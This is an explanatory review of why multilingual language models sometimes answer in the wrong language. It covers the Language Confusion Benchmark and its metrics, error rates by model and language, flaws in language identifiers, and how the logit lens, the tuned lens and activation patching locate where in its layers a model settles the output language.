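# Where in its layers a language model settles its output language, and why it sometimes answers in the wrong one

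## What it means for a model to commit to an output language

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages with a single set of weights. To answer a question, it has to settle both what to say and which language to say it in, and it can get the content right but the language wrong. For example, a user who asks in Chinese how to clean and care for chopsticks may receive sensible advice in English. That question is one of the test prompts that Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) gave to a dozen chat models in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote every line of its reply in Chinese for 8% of the Chinese prompts, and every line in Turkish for 18% of the Turkish ones. Its successor Llama 3.1, at the same size, did so for 99% and 100%, so neither the model's size nor these two languages make the failure inevitable.

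Marchisio and colleagues named this error language confusion. It occurs when some or all of a model's output is in a language other than the target language, which is the language the reply should be in. The user may name the target language ("reply in Turkish") or imply it by writing in it. The error can affect a whole reply, part of one, or a single word. Asked in Japanese for an article on rowing, Llama 3 wrote one entirely in English. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B answered a Chinese question about the uses of oil in Chinese as far as a list of frying methods, then continued in German. Cohere's Command R put the English word "would" into a Korean text for schoolchildren. Language confusion covers only unwanted switches, so it excludes code-switching, the linguistic term for bilingual people's deliberate switches between languages. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion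 in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) notes that machine translation research has an older name for much the same fault, off-target translation.

A model can become more accurate while replying less often in the target language. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3-32B, a model from Alibaba, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the whole prompt was in the target language, the model answered about 52% of the questions correctly, and about 45% of its replies were in that language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the target language, accuracy rose to 60.5%, but the share of replies in the target language fell to 8%. English instructions arguably make English a reasonable choice, so the 8% depends on treating the question's language as the target. This objection doesn't apply to the 45%, because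 the whole prompt was in the target language.

### From a prompt to the next word

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often compare them by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, for example, has a relative depth of 0.5.

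Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier token positions into the current one; it consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own way of choosing where to look. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a^{(\ell)}$ for the contribution of attention and $m^{(\ell)}$ for that of the feed-forward block,

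$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}.$$

The vector is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have added so far, as a short primer in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes it. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a state. Since layers only add, what layer 1 adds can still be there at layer 30, unless another layer adds its opposite. It can remain there even if no later layer uses it.

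After the last layer, the model rescales the final state and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

This procedure has no setting for the language. Chinese and English tokens are candidates in the same list. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which five candidates could follow "the quick brown". "Fox" has a score of 0.75, which gives it a probability of a little over a third. The Chinese word for fox has a score of −0.20 and a probability of about 14%, so a model with those scores would switch to Chinese roughly one time in seven, even though the English word is more likely.

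### Three meanings of "committed"

When a researcher reports that a model has committed to Turkish by some layer, the claim can rest on three different tests.

The weakest is that the language is *decodable*, meaning that a simple classifier, usually called a probe, can identify it from the states at that layer. The language becomes decodable almost immediately. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports probe accuracy above 90% at every layer of six models, with accuracy rising by about 76 percentage points between the raw token vectors and the output of the first layer. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a classifier on about 200 languages at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1, stayed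 between 0.88 and 0.91 across the layers.

Some languages are easy to identify by their script. Thai, which shares its script with no other language in their data, scored 0.99 or better everywhere, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, stayed below 0.78. More important, these classifiers identify the language of the sentence the model is reading, which can differ from the language the reply needs, as when an English prompt ends "reply in Turkish". A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it when generating text, a point that *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) takes from earlier work on probing.

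A stronger claim is that the state at a layer *controls* the language, so that replacing the state changes the language of the reply. Researchers usually test this with activation patching, which overwrites a state in one run with the state from another. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) applied it to Gemma-3-4B with translation prompts. Patching in a state from a prompt that asked for English had almost no effect before layer 15, but from about layer 16 on it turned most of the outputs English.

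The remaining test is whether the language *leads*, meaning that its words rank highest when one applies the output matrix to an intermediate state (a technique called the logit lens). This tends to happen in late layers. Tamo and colleagues found that words of the target language overtook English in Qwen-3-32B only after layer 55, and *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) places the shift in Llama-3.1 around the fourth-to-last layer.

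An invented model shows how all three can be true of one network at different layers. It has ten layers and a vocabulary of two words, English *water* and Turkish *su*. The state at the last position of the prompt consists of three numbers: a meaning, a language mark and a word form. The output matrix scores *water* as meaning minus word form and *su* as meaning plus word form, and it ignores the language mark.

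The user asks in Turkish what comes out of a tap. Layer 1 sets the mark to 0.2, or to −0.2 if the prompt is English. In layer 4, attention collects information from the rest of the prompt. It adds 2 to the meaning and 2 to the mark (−2 if the prompt is English). It also adds −1 to the word form for every prompt, which is a constant bias towards English. The feed-forward block of layer 8 adds 3 to the word form if the mark is positive, and otherwise adds nothing. The other layers do nothing.

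| After layer | State (meaning, mark, word form) | Probe reads | Reply if the state from an English run replaces it | Word that leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | (0, 0.2, 0) | Turkish | *su* | neither |
| 4–7 | (2, 2.2, −1) | Turkish | *water* | *water* |
| 8–10 | (2, 2.2, 2) | Turkish | *water* | *su* |

Replacing the state after layer 2 doesn't change the reply, which is still *su*. The mark drops to −0.2, but layer 4 then adds 2 from the Turkish prompt, which makes the total positive again. The same replacement after layer 5 sets the mark to −2.2. Layer 8 then adds nothing, *water* wins by 3 to 1, and the reply is English. But decoding the untouched Turkish run at layer 5 would also show *water* ahead, because *su* only takes the lead at layer 8, by 4 to 0.

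The onset layer, the first layer at which a test detects an effect, is thus 1, 4 or 8 depending on the test, and none of these is the single layer where the model committed to Turkish. The replacement at layer 2 failed because the language was still available at other positions of the prompt, from which layer 4 could fetch it. Qian and Scherrer caution that their own negative results may have a similar explanation. They changed only a single state at the last position, and a signal that seems absent there may sit elsewhere or be spread over several layers.

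### The three-phase account as a hypothesis

Much of the literature works with a simple picture in which early layers map input from any language into a shared space, middle layers work on the content there, and late layers turn the result into a specific language. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls this a hypothesis, credits it to Zhao and colleagues (2024), and uses it to divide a 24-layer model into layers 0–9, 10–15 and 16–23. The upper boundary comes from logit-lens readings, so the division cannot count as independent support for the picture.

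There is evidence that languages share a space in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares how similar the model's states are for translated sentence pairs and for unrelated pairs, and finds the gap widest in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) breaks the computation of Llama 3.2 1B into small interpretable units, and reports language-specific units in the early and late layers and language-neutral ones in between. The shared space seems to be closer to whichever language dominated training. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) decodes intermediate states and finds nothing readable in the early layers, then the dominant language, then the language of the input. In a model trained mostly on Chinese, English text passes through a stage closer to Chinese. In BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced,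 no language clearly dominates the middle layers, and the nearest tokens are mostly symbols without clear meaning.

Martins and Dunn argue that the middle layers keep information about the language alongside content shared across languages. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, the same model in which the transcoder study found language-neutral units. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions and computed an average state for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, about 98% or 99% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences lay closest to the average of their own language.

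The two findings are compatible. In the middle layers of Qwen-3-32B, Tamo and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 between English prompts and their Spanish or French versions. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$ of that length. If the difference points in roughly the same direction for every Spanish prompt, a probe will easily detect it, even when the states are very similar overall.

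So the strict version of the account, in which the middle layers carry no trace of the language, looks wrong for at least one small model. The looser version, in which the middle layers hold both shared meaning and the language and later layers determine the wording, could still be true, but it is less informative because it doesn't specify which layers determine the language. If the late layers alone determined it, replacing a state halfway through the layers should change the content of a reply but not its language. The Gemma result is evidence against this, at least when the new language is English. English may well be a special case, because the shared space of such models is heavily skewed towards it.

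### Each token reopens the choice

The process described so far produces one token. To produce the next, the model runs through all its layers again with that token added to its input, and nothing in the process requires it to continue in the same language. A reply in Turkish usually stays in Turkish because the prompt and the reply so far are both in Turkish, and attention can draw on both.

The first few tokens have an unusually large influence on the output language. Qian and Scherrer changed the model's internal state only while it produced the first token, yet whole translations came out in the other language. The change lasts in two ways. The first word is now in the new language and becomes part of the input to every later step. The model also keeps stored results from the altered position, which attention uses again at each step.

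The text already written influences which language the model uses next, but doesn't settle it. Mixtral had written a run of Chinese in its answer about oil before the first German word appeared, and the rest was German. Command R wrote the English word "would" in a Korean reply, then immediately returned to Korean. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined positions where a token in another language had entered the pool from which Qwen3-8B draws its next token, and found a token in the right language among the three most probable 99.29% of the time. A measurement taken at the end of the prompt bears on the first token of the reply. If the reply switches language at its fortieth token, the relevant internal states are those that produced that token.

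## Measuring how often a model answers in the wrong language

Before researchers can trace language confusion to a layer, they need to know how often it happens, in which languages, and whether the replies they count as wrong really are. Most start from the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues released in 2024.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The benchmark covers 15 languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In the monolingual setting, which has 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting, 4,500 English prompts ask for a reply in another language. Some of these are short requests, such as one for an essay in Korean. Others, with a median length of 159 words, combine several tasks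 and end with an instruction such as "Reply in Turkish".

The model writes at most 100 tokens per prompt. A program splits each reply into lines and passes each line to fastText, a small classifier that predicts its language. The line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the target language. Line accuracy, a less strict measure, is the share of lines across all replies that are in the target language.

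Suppose a model is asked for ten replies in Korean. It writes five lines for each, and four of the replies contain one English line each. Only six replies are entirely in Korean, so the line-level pass rate is 60%. But 46 of the 50 lines are in Korean, so line accuracy is 92%. If those four replies had been entirely in English, both measures would be 60%. A large gap between the two measures therefore suggests stray lines, and a small gap suggests whole replies in the wrong language.

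Single words need a different test, because fastText is unreliable on very short texts. For the six languages in the word-level test that don't use the Latin alphabet, the program looks for English dictionary words, skipping capitalised ones because they are often names or acronyms. For languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts. The word-level pass rate is the share of replies with no such words or characters, among those that passed the line test. If one of the six passing Korean replies contained a stray "would", the word-level pass rate would be 5/6, or 83%.

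Marchisio and colleagues combine the line-level rate $L$ and the word-level rate $W$ into their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2LW}{L+W},$$

which comes to about 70% in this example. The harmonic mean stays low if either rate is low. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic has a word-level pass rate of 100%, but its combined score is only 2%.

### Rates by language

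*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* reports monolingual results for Llama3-8B, Meta's small 2024 model, and for a version further trained on multilingual instructions. Some of these results are below, in percent.

| Language | Pass rate, Llama3-8B | Line accuracy, Llama3-8B | Pass rate after multilingual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
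| English | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Spanish | 73.0 | 77.1 | 98.3 |
| French | 59.3 | 64.1 | 95.9 |
| Arabic | 33.0 | 33.7 | 98.3 |
| German | 19.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 15.1 | 97.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 96.8 |

The average of 36.5% includes English; the other 14 languages average 32%. German does worse than Arabic, although it shares an alphabet with English and has far more text on the web, so neither script nor the amount of training data alone can explain the ranking. Line accuracy is only slightly higher than the pass rate in most languages, so when Llama3-8B failed, it mostly wrote the whole reply in the wrong language, usually English. The gap is somewhat larger for Hindi, which suggests more replies that mix Hindi with another language.

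The tuned model has the same architecture and size, so the difference between 36.5% and 96.8% must come from the changed weights. Comparing the two models can therefore help identify which parts of the network affect the output language.

These rates are now out of date. Even in 2024, several models had largely solved the monolingual setting, with Llama 3.1 70B averaging 99.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 98.9%. The cross-lingual setting was harder. GPT-4o fell to 92.4%, and to 82.1% on the long, complex prompts, while Llama 3.1 fell to 81.4%, and to 51.5% for Korean. Cross-lingual prompts request Korean explicitly, which is clearer than implying it, but the rest of the prompt is in English, which favors an English answer.

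*Language Confusion Gate* reports how often 2025 models' replies in a translation test contained stray characters from the wrong script. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat had stray Latin letters in 0.67% of replies and stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57%. The figures were 0.35% and zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and 5.07% and 2.27% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. These rates are not directly comparable with the pass rates above, because the task is different and the test would miss a reply in the wrong language but the right script. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can reason in one language and answer in another, so *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately.

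### Solving the task and controlling the language

The Language Confusion Benchmark ignores whether a reply is any good. To compare language control with task performance, Tamo and colleagues put questions with known answers to Qwen-3-32B and to BLOOM-7.1B, an older multilingual model, in four kinds of prompt:

- monolingual, with the instructions and the question in the target language;
- code-switched, with English instructions and a question in the target language;
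- English distractor, which adds wrong answers in English;
- bilingual answer, which offers the correct answer in both English and the target language.

The questions came from MMLU, MGSM (school mathematics problems) and XQuAD (questions answered by a phrase in a given passage). Language consistency is the share of replies whose main language, as detected by LangDetect, is the target language. This measure is more lenient than the line-level pass rate, because a stray English line usually doesn't change a reply's main language. Task performance is accuracy, except on XQuAD, where it is an F1 score for overlap with the correct phrase. All values are percentages.

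| Prompt | Test | Qwen: consistency | Qwen: task | BLOOM: consistency | BLOOM: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | MMLU | 45.17 | 51.77 | 67.98 | 15.83 |
| Monolingual | MGSM | 65.56 | 66.60 | 34.00 | 0.67 |
| Monolingual | XQuAD | 81.05 | 55.54 | 98.32 | 4.18 |
| Code-switched | MMLU | 8.35 | 60.50 | 29.49 | 22.31 |
| Code-switched | MGSM | 6.84 | 57.00 | 18.41 | 0.40 |
| Code-switched | XQuAD | 11.01 | 52.65 | 71.23 | 6.58 |
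| English distractor | MMLU | 23.54 | 36.93 | 40.00 | 10.51 |
| Bilingual answer | MMLU | 23.50 | 35.76 | 59.61 | 9.36 |

Tamo and colleagues distinguish two failures. One is a correct answer in the wrong language, which is typical of Qwen with code-switched prompts. The other is a reply in the right language that fails a task the model could probably do in English. BLOOM's results on XQuAD look like an extreme case of the second failure, with 98% of replies in the target language but an F1 of 4. However, a model this weak may not be able to do the task in any language.

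Qwen's code-switched results are the better evidence that language consistency and task performance can change separately. Consistency fell sharply on all three tests, while task performance rose only on MMLU and fell by 3 points on XQuAD and by 10 on MGSM. English instructions therefore don't reliably improve the answers, but they affect the language many times more than the content. The distractor prompts are less informative here because both measures fell.

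The drop on MMLU may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the two averages may cover different languages. The paper lists English among the six languages averaged. If Qwen answered nearly all English questions in English, these alone would raise the code-switched average to about 17%, twice the reported 8.35%. Perhaps that average leaves English out, since a prompt with English instructions and an English question isn't code-switched. If the monolingual average does include English, at close to 100%, the other five languages averaged about 34%. The drop for those five would then be from 34% to 8%, which is still large.

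In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models four worked examples in one language and a task in another, for many pairs of languages. They also ran the Language Confusion Benchmark with examples in each language. Pairs with good task results sometimes also had little confusion, but this varied between tasks and models. They conclude that language confusion is a separate problem from uneven task performance.

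### When the prompt mixes languages

Calculating any of these rates requires a target language, and a prompt that mixes languages may not have an obvious one. Users who write such prompts seldom say which language they want back. In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 335 real conversations in which users mixed Korean and English, and found an explicit request for an output language in only 45.

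Oh and colleagues therefore base their benchmark on the reply language people expect. Three native speakers of English and three of Korean read each prompt as if they had written it, chose the language they would expect in reply, and rated how much a reply in the other language would bother them. Oh and colleagues kept the prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. For more than 90% of these, the annotators rated a reply in the other language as either annoying enough that users would specify the language next time or bad enough that they would reject it.

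The annotators' choices follow a fairly simple pattern. If a sentence in one language contains a few words from another, the reply should be in the language that supplies the grammar, which linguists call the matrix language. An English question about warm-up sets calls for an English answer, even if the user writes "warm-up sets" in Korean. If the instruction is in one language and the accompanying text in another, the reply language depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article expects it in Korean, but if they ask for an edit of an English draft, they expect English, because the result has to fit the draft.

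For question answering, OLA's annotators expected the reply to be in the language of the instruction. This supports the earlier objection to the 8% that Tamo and colleagues measured with English instructions, because many of Qwen's English replies were arguably what a user would want.

Of the studies in this section, OLA reports rates for the newest models, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Their errors run in the opposite direction to Llama 3's. When a Korean sentence contained English phrases, both models replied in Korean every time. When an English sentence contained Korean phrases, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 21.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20.2%. GPT-5.1's rate was 8.8% with Chinese phrases and 16.9% with Indonesian ones. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation. Qwen 2.5, an older model with 32 billion parameters,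 did much better with Korean phrases, replying in English 71.7% of the time. These scores are lenient, since a reply counts as correct if most of its sentences are in the expected language.

When Oh and colleagues added an explicit instruction such as "respond in English", all five models in the study scored close to 100%, so the models could write in the expected language but chose the wrong one without the instruction. Replies tended to follow superficial features of the prompt, such as the proportion of Korean letters and the language of the last word, though the language of the first word made no difference. In another test, the models had to name the output language before answering. On average, over 92% of the replies were in the named language, even when it was the wrong one. This is consistent with the models choosing the wrong language and then following that choice correctly, but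 naming the language may itself have influenced the reply, because a model continues from the text it has already written.

The Korean–English results are the most reliable. For the Chinese and Indonesian prompts, Oh and colleagues checked the wording themselves but did not fully annotate which language readers would expect the answer in.

A model can answer in the wrong language even when the target language is clear, if the prompt contains irrelevant text in another language. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added irrelevant Hindi text to trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B then replied in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, 58.2% of the time, while four other small models did so at most 1.2% of the time. Llama's accuracy also fell by 29 percentage points, though part of the drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match with the reference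 answer and so could count a correct name in Devanagari as an error. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion* found almost no confusion in the same Llama model on the monolingual benchmark, so a high score on clean prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to the right language on contaminated ones.

### Errors of the language identifier

Every rate so far depends on automatic language identification. Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words, because it is less precise on shorter ones, and Philippy and colleagues follow the same rule. The line test therefore misses a three-word English heading in a Turkish reply. For similar reasons, the benchmark leaves out prompts that call for one-word answers, lists, code, equations or formats such as HTML, so its rates don't cover these requests, which programmers and students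 often make.

The word-level test has larger gaps. In a Korean reply it looks only for English words, so it would miss the Ukrainian words that *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports in one by Llama-3.1-8B. In a French reply it looks for characters outside the Latin alphabet, so it would normally miss a Spanish word.

Choo and colleagues, who developed a training method against language confusion, used a detector that checks the script of every character. It ignores capitalised words, units of measurement, function names, email addresses and web addresses, because these can legitimately appear in Latin letters in Chinese or Arabic text. In a manual check of 10,937 flagged words, only 9 were false alarms. They also put the risk of missed errors at practically zero, but this can only be true of errors that change the script. A Persian word in an Arabic reply, or a Chinese word in a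 Japanese one, may consist entirely of permitted characters. Oh and colleagues left Chinese characters out of their own count of stray characters in Korean replies because Korean writers sometimes use them.

The definition of an error can affect the measured rate more than the detector's accuracy does. Choo and colleagues tested four small models with Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese as target languages. On average, 96.68% of replies passed when they ignored English words, but only 63.27% passed when they counted English words as errors. On the cross-lingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark, the pass rate fell from 93.66% to 43.88%. English terms are normal in technical writing in many languages, so the stricter method counts a lot of text as errors that readers would accept. But ignoring English words would pass a reply written entirely in English, which is the most common failure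 of the older Llama models. Two sound studies can therefore report very different rates for the same model because they treat English words differently.

Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that existing language identifiers often fail to separate closely related languages, such as Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, or the Scandinavian languages, and also mistake noise for real text. Combining several identifiers improved precision but left much more text in less common languages without a label. *CommonLID* (2026), a set of human-labeled web text in 109 languages, shows that earlier tests overestimated the accuracy of identifiers for many languages. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) makes a similar point about slang, misspellings and text that mixes languages, the kind that language confusion produces.

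A strict pass rate magnifies such errors. If fastText misjudges 1% of lines, a model that always writes five-line replies in the right language will have a line accuracy of 99% but a pass rate of only $0.99^5 \approx 95\%$. Marchisio and colleagues' results may show this effect. Eight of their models, from Meta, Cohere and OpenAI, had monolingual averages above 98%, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. It is unlikely that three companies all neglected the same language. FastText may be mistaking some Indonesian lines for Malay, which is very similar, but the models could also be writing Malay. Someone who reads both languages would have to check the failed lines to find out.

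Better tools for identifying the language of single words would help measure replies that switch language partway. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* reports that language models detect word-level switches with an F1 of only 79 to 86, too low for automatic scoring. *MixLID* (2026), a newer language identifier, labels each token separately. Its test data include 11 language pairs, but a program produced the labels for these pairs, so a high score on them would partly measure agreement with that program.

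## Reading the language at each layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate state to show which words are most probable at that layer. It is the most direct way to look for a language inside a model because it needs no training and its results are ordinary words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Researchers call the language of a layer's most probable words that layer's latent language.

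### From a state to a language probability

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final state of a model with $L$ layers is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right).$$

The logit lens drops the sum, so it gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. With $U$ for the output matrix and "norm" for the rescaling that the model applies to its final state, the probabilities over the vocabulary are

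$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right).$$

To turn token probabilities into a probability for each language, the researcher picks a prompt with one obvious answer, lists the tokens that can begin that answer in each language, and adds up the probabilities of each language's tokens.

Suppose a model has to produce the French word for flower. After some middle layer, the scores (or logits) are 4 for *flower* and 2 for *fleur*. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, English would have a probability of $e^4/(e^4+e^2) \approx 88\%$. In a later layer the scores are 4 and 7, and English drops to $e^4/(e^4+e^7) \approx 5\%$. It drops only because the later layers raised the score of *fleur*. The score of *flower* is still 4, so they haven't removed anything English from the state.

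If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and all the others score 0, the same scores give *flower* a probability of 0.17% and *fleur* 0.02% in the middle layer. English is still ahead by the same ratio, but both words are unlikely. A lead for English therefore means little unless the probabilities are high.

The example is also flawed because both words begin with "fl". If "fl" is a token, its probability counts towards both languages, which real studies have to avoid. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which started the debate about latent English, left out words that share their first token with the English translation, such as French *photographier*.

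### What the tuned lens adds

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this often fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model, the logit lens systematically favored some tokens over others. Its token probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's actual ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest models they compared in the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top token was often the one the model had last read.

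Their tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to those of the model's final layer. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The resulting predictions are more accurate and much less biased than the logit lens's. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens tend to have a large influence on the model's output, so the tuned lens's predictions aren't simply a product of the added correction.

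This training can hide a model's latent language. If the middle layers favor *flower* and the last layer favors *fleur*, the correction that best matches the last layer turns *flower* into *fleur*. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, since they were looking for a detour through English.

The invented ten-layer model from the first section shows how this could happen. After layer 5 of the Turkish run, the state is (2, 2.2, −1) and *water* leads *su* by 3 to 1. A tuned lens for this layer could add 0.68 times the language mark, plus 1.5, to the word form. For the Turkish prompt this adds about 3, which puts *su* ahead by 4 to 0, as in the final output. For an English prompt, where the mark is −2.2, it adds almost nothing and *water* stays ahead. The lens matches the final output in both cases, but only by performing a step that the model itself doesn't perform until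 layer 8. A tuned lens that shows Turkish at layer 5 is therefore evidence, like a successful probe, that the language can be decoded there, but not that the model has already turned this information into Turkish words.

### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of their training data and Chinese 0.13%, which still amounts to 2.6 billion tokens. The prompts came from three tasks:

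- translation, in which the model sees four words with their translations and has to translate a fifth;
- repetition, in which it has to copy a word in the same language;
- cloze, in which it has to fill in the missing word of a sentence.

The main results are for Chinese, because many Chinese words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues used 139 of them, each with a single-token English translation, and repeated the tests in German, French and Russian. They read the state at the last position of the prompt.

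In the 80-layer 70B model, translation into Chinese went through three phases. In layers 1–40, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary, was about 14 bits. This is close to the maximum of about 15 bits for 32,000 tokens, so the lens produced little more than noise. In layers 41–70, the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became the more probable one only in layers 71–80. The smaller models and Mistral-7B, which is from another company, went through the same phases in the same order.

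It would be easy to conclude that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues reject this reading because of a second measurement, which they call token energy. It compares the direction of a state $h$ with the directions of the $v$ rows $u_t$ of the output matrix, one for each token:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}.$$

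The denominator is the same quantity for the tokens themselves, so a state has an energy of 1 if it points along the output tokens as much as a typical token does. In the 70B model, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese became dominant. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the lens. Later layers can still use information in those directions, such as the language mark in the invented model, which has no effect on the output matrix's result.

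Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts rather than with English words. In their account, the vector for a concept lies closer to its English word than to its Chinese one because the model saw much more English in training. A lens would then rank the English word above the Chinese one even if the model never selected an English word, and the same state could also encode the target language.

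The low token energy fits this account but doesn't prove it. It shows there is room for information that the lens can't detect, but doesn't show what that information is, and Wendler and colleagues say they know little about the structure of the concept space. A simpler mechanism would produce the same readings. In the invented model, layer 4 adds a constant bias towards English to every prompt, so *water* leads until layer 8 even though no concept is closer to English.

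In one exception, Llama-2 had to repeat a Chinese word, and the Chinese word became probable at the same time as the English one or even before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own single-token words. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones. Their Estonian results count against this explanation, because only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers of the repetition task, much like Chinese. Copying may require less processing of meaning, but this wouldn't explain why English still came first when the model repeated German, French or Russian words.

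### Reading whole replies

Prompts with a single correct word are far from normal use. Tamo and colleagues adapted the logit lens to whole replies in *LINGUAMAP*. At every position of a reply, they decode the most probable token at each layer, which gives one string of tokens per layer. They join the tokens into words and pass each word to LangDetect, which estimates its language from character statistics. If layer $\ell$ yields $M$ words, and $p_j^{(\ell)}(\lambda)$ is LangDetect's probability that word $j$ belongs to language $\lambda$, the language's score at that layer is the average

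$$P^{(\ell)}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{(\ell)}(\lambda).$$

This method doesn't require a known answer, but it also doesn't check whether the decoded words make sense. LangDetect divides its probability among languages even when the input is noise. Errors are probably more common for Spanish and French, which share an alphabet with English, than for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The paper's formula leaves out the final normalization. If the code does too, some of the top tokens may differ from those the standard logit lens would give.

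Tamo and colleagues applied this to MMLU questions in these five languages. In Qwen-3-32B, the target languages overtook English after layer 55 of 64, a relative depth of 0.86, close to the 0.88 at which Chinese took over in Llama-2-70B. In the smaller Qwen-3-8B, English dominated most layers and only French partly recovered, after layer 25. BLOOM-7.1B showed no English bias. With prompts entirely in the target language, English scored below 0.1 at every layer, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese scored between 0.4 and 1 up to layer 10, fell in the middle layers and recovered after layer 20.

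The BLOOM result is less reliable than it looks. Belrose and colleagues found that, in a much smaller BLOOM model, the logit lens often returns the token the model has just read. In a Hindi reply, that token is usually Hindi, so the high scores in the early layers may reflect the input rather than an early choice of output language. BLOOM's readings also varied widely between prompts, which Tamo and colleagues attribute to states that mix several languages.

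The Qwen curves have a different problem, which is that they average replies in the right language with replies in the wrong one. At the last layer, a correctly computed logit lens gives the model's output. Most of Qwen-3-32B's replies to MMLU prompts were in the wrong language, so the average must show a lot of English in the last layers, and with English instructions almost nothing else. Tamo and colleagues describe the target language as failing to recover in this case, but the end of the curve adds no information beyond the language of the replies. Learning how Qwen settles on Hindi would require separate curves for the replies in Hindi and those that weren't.

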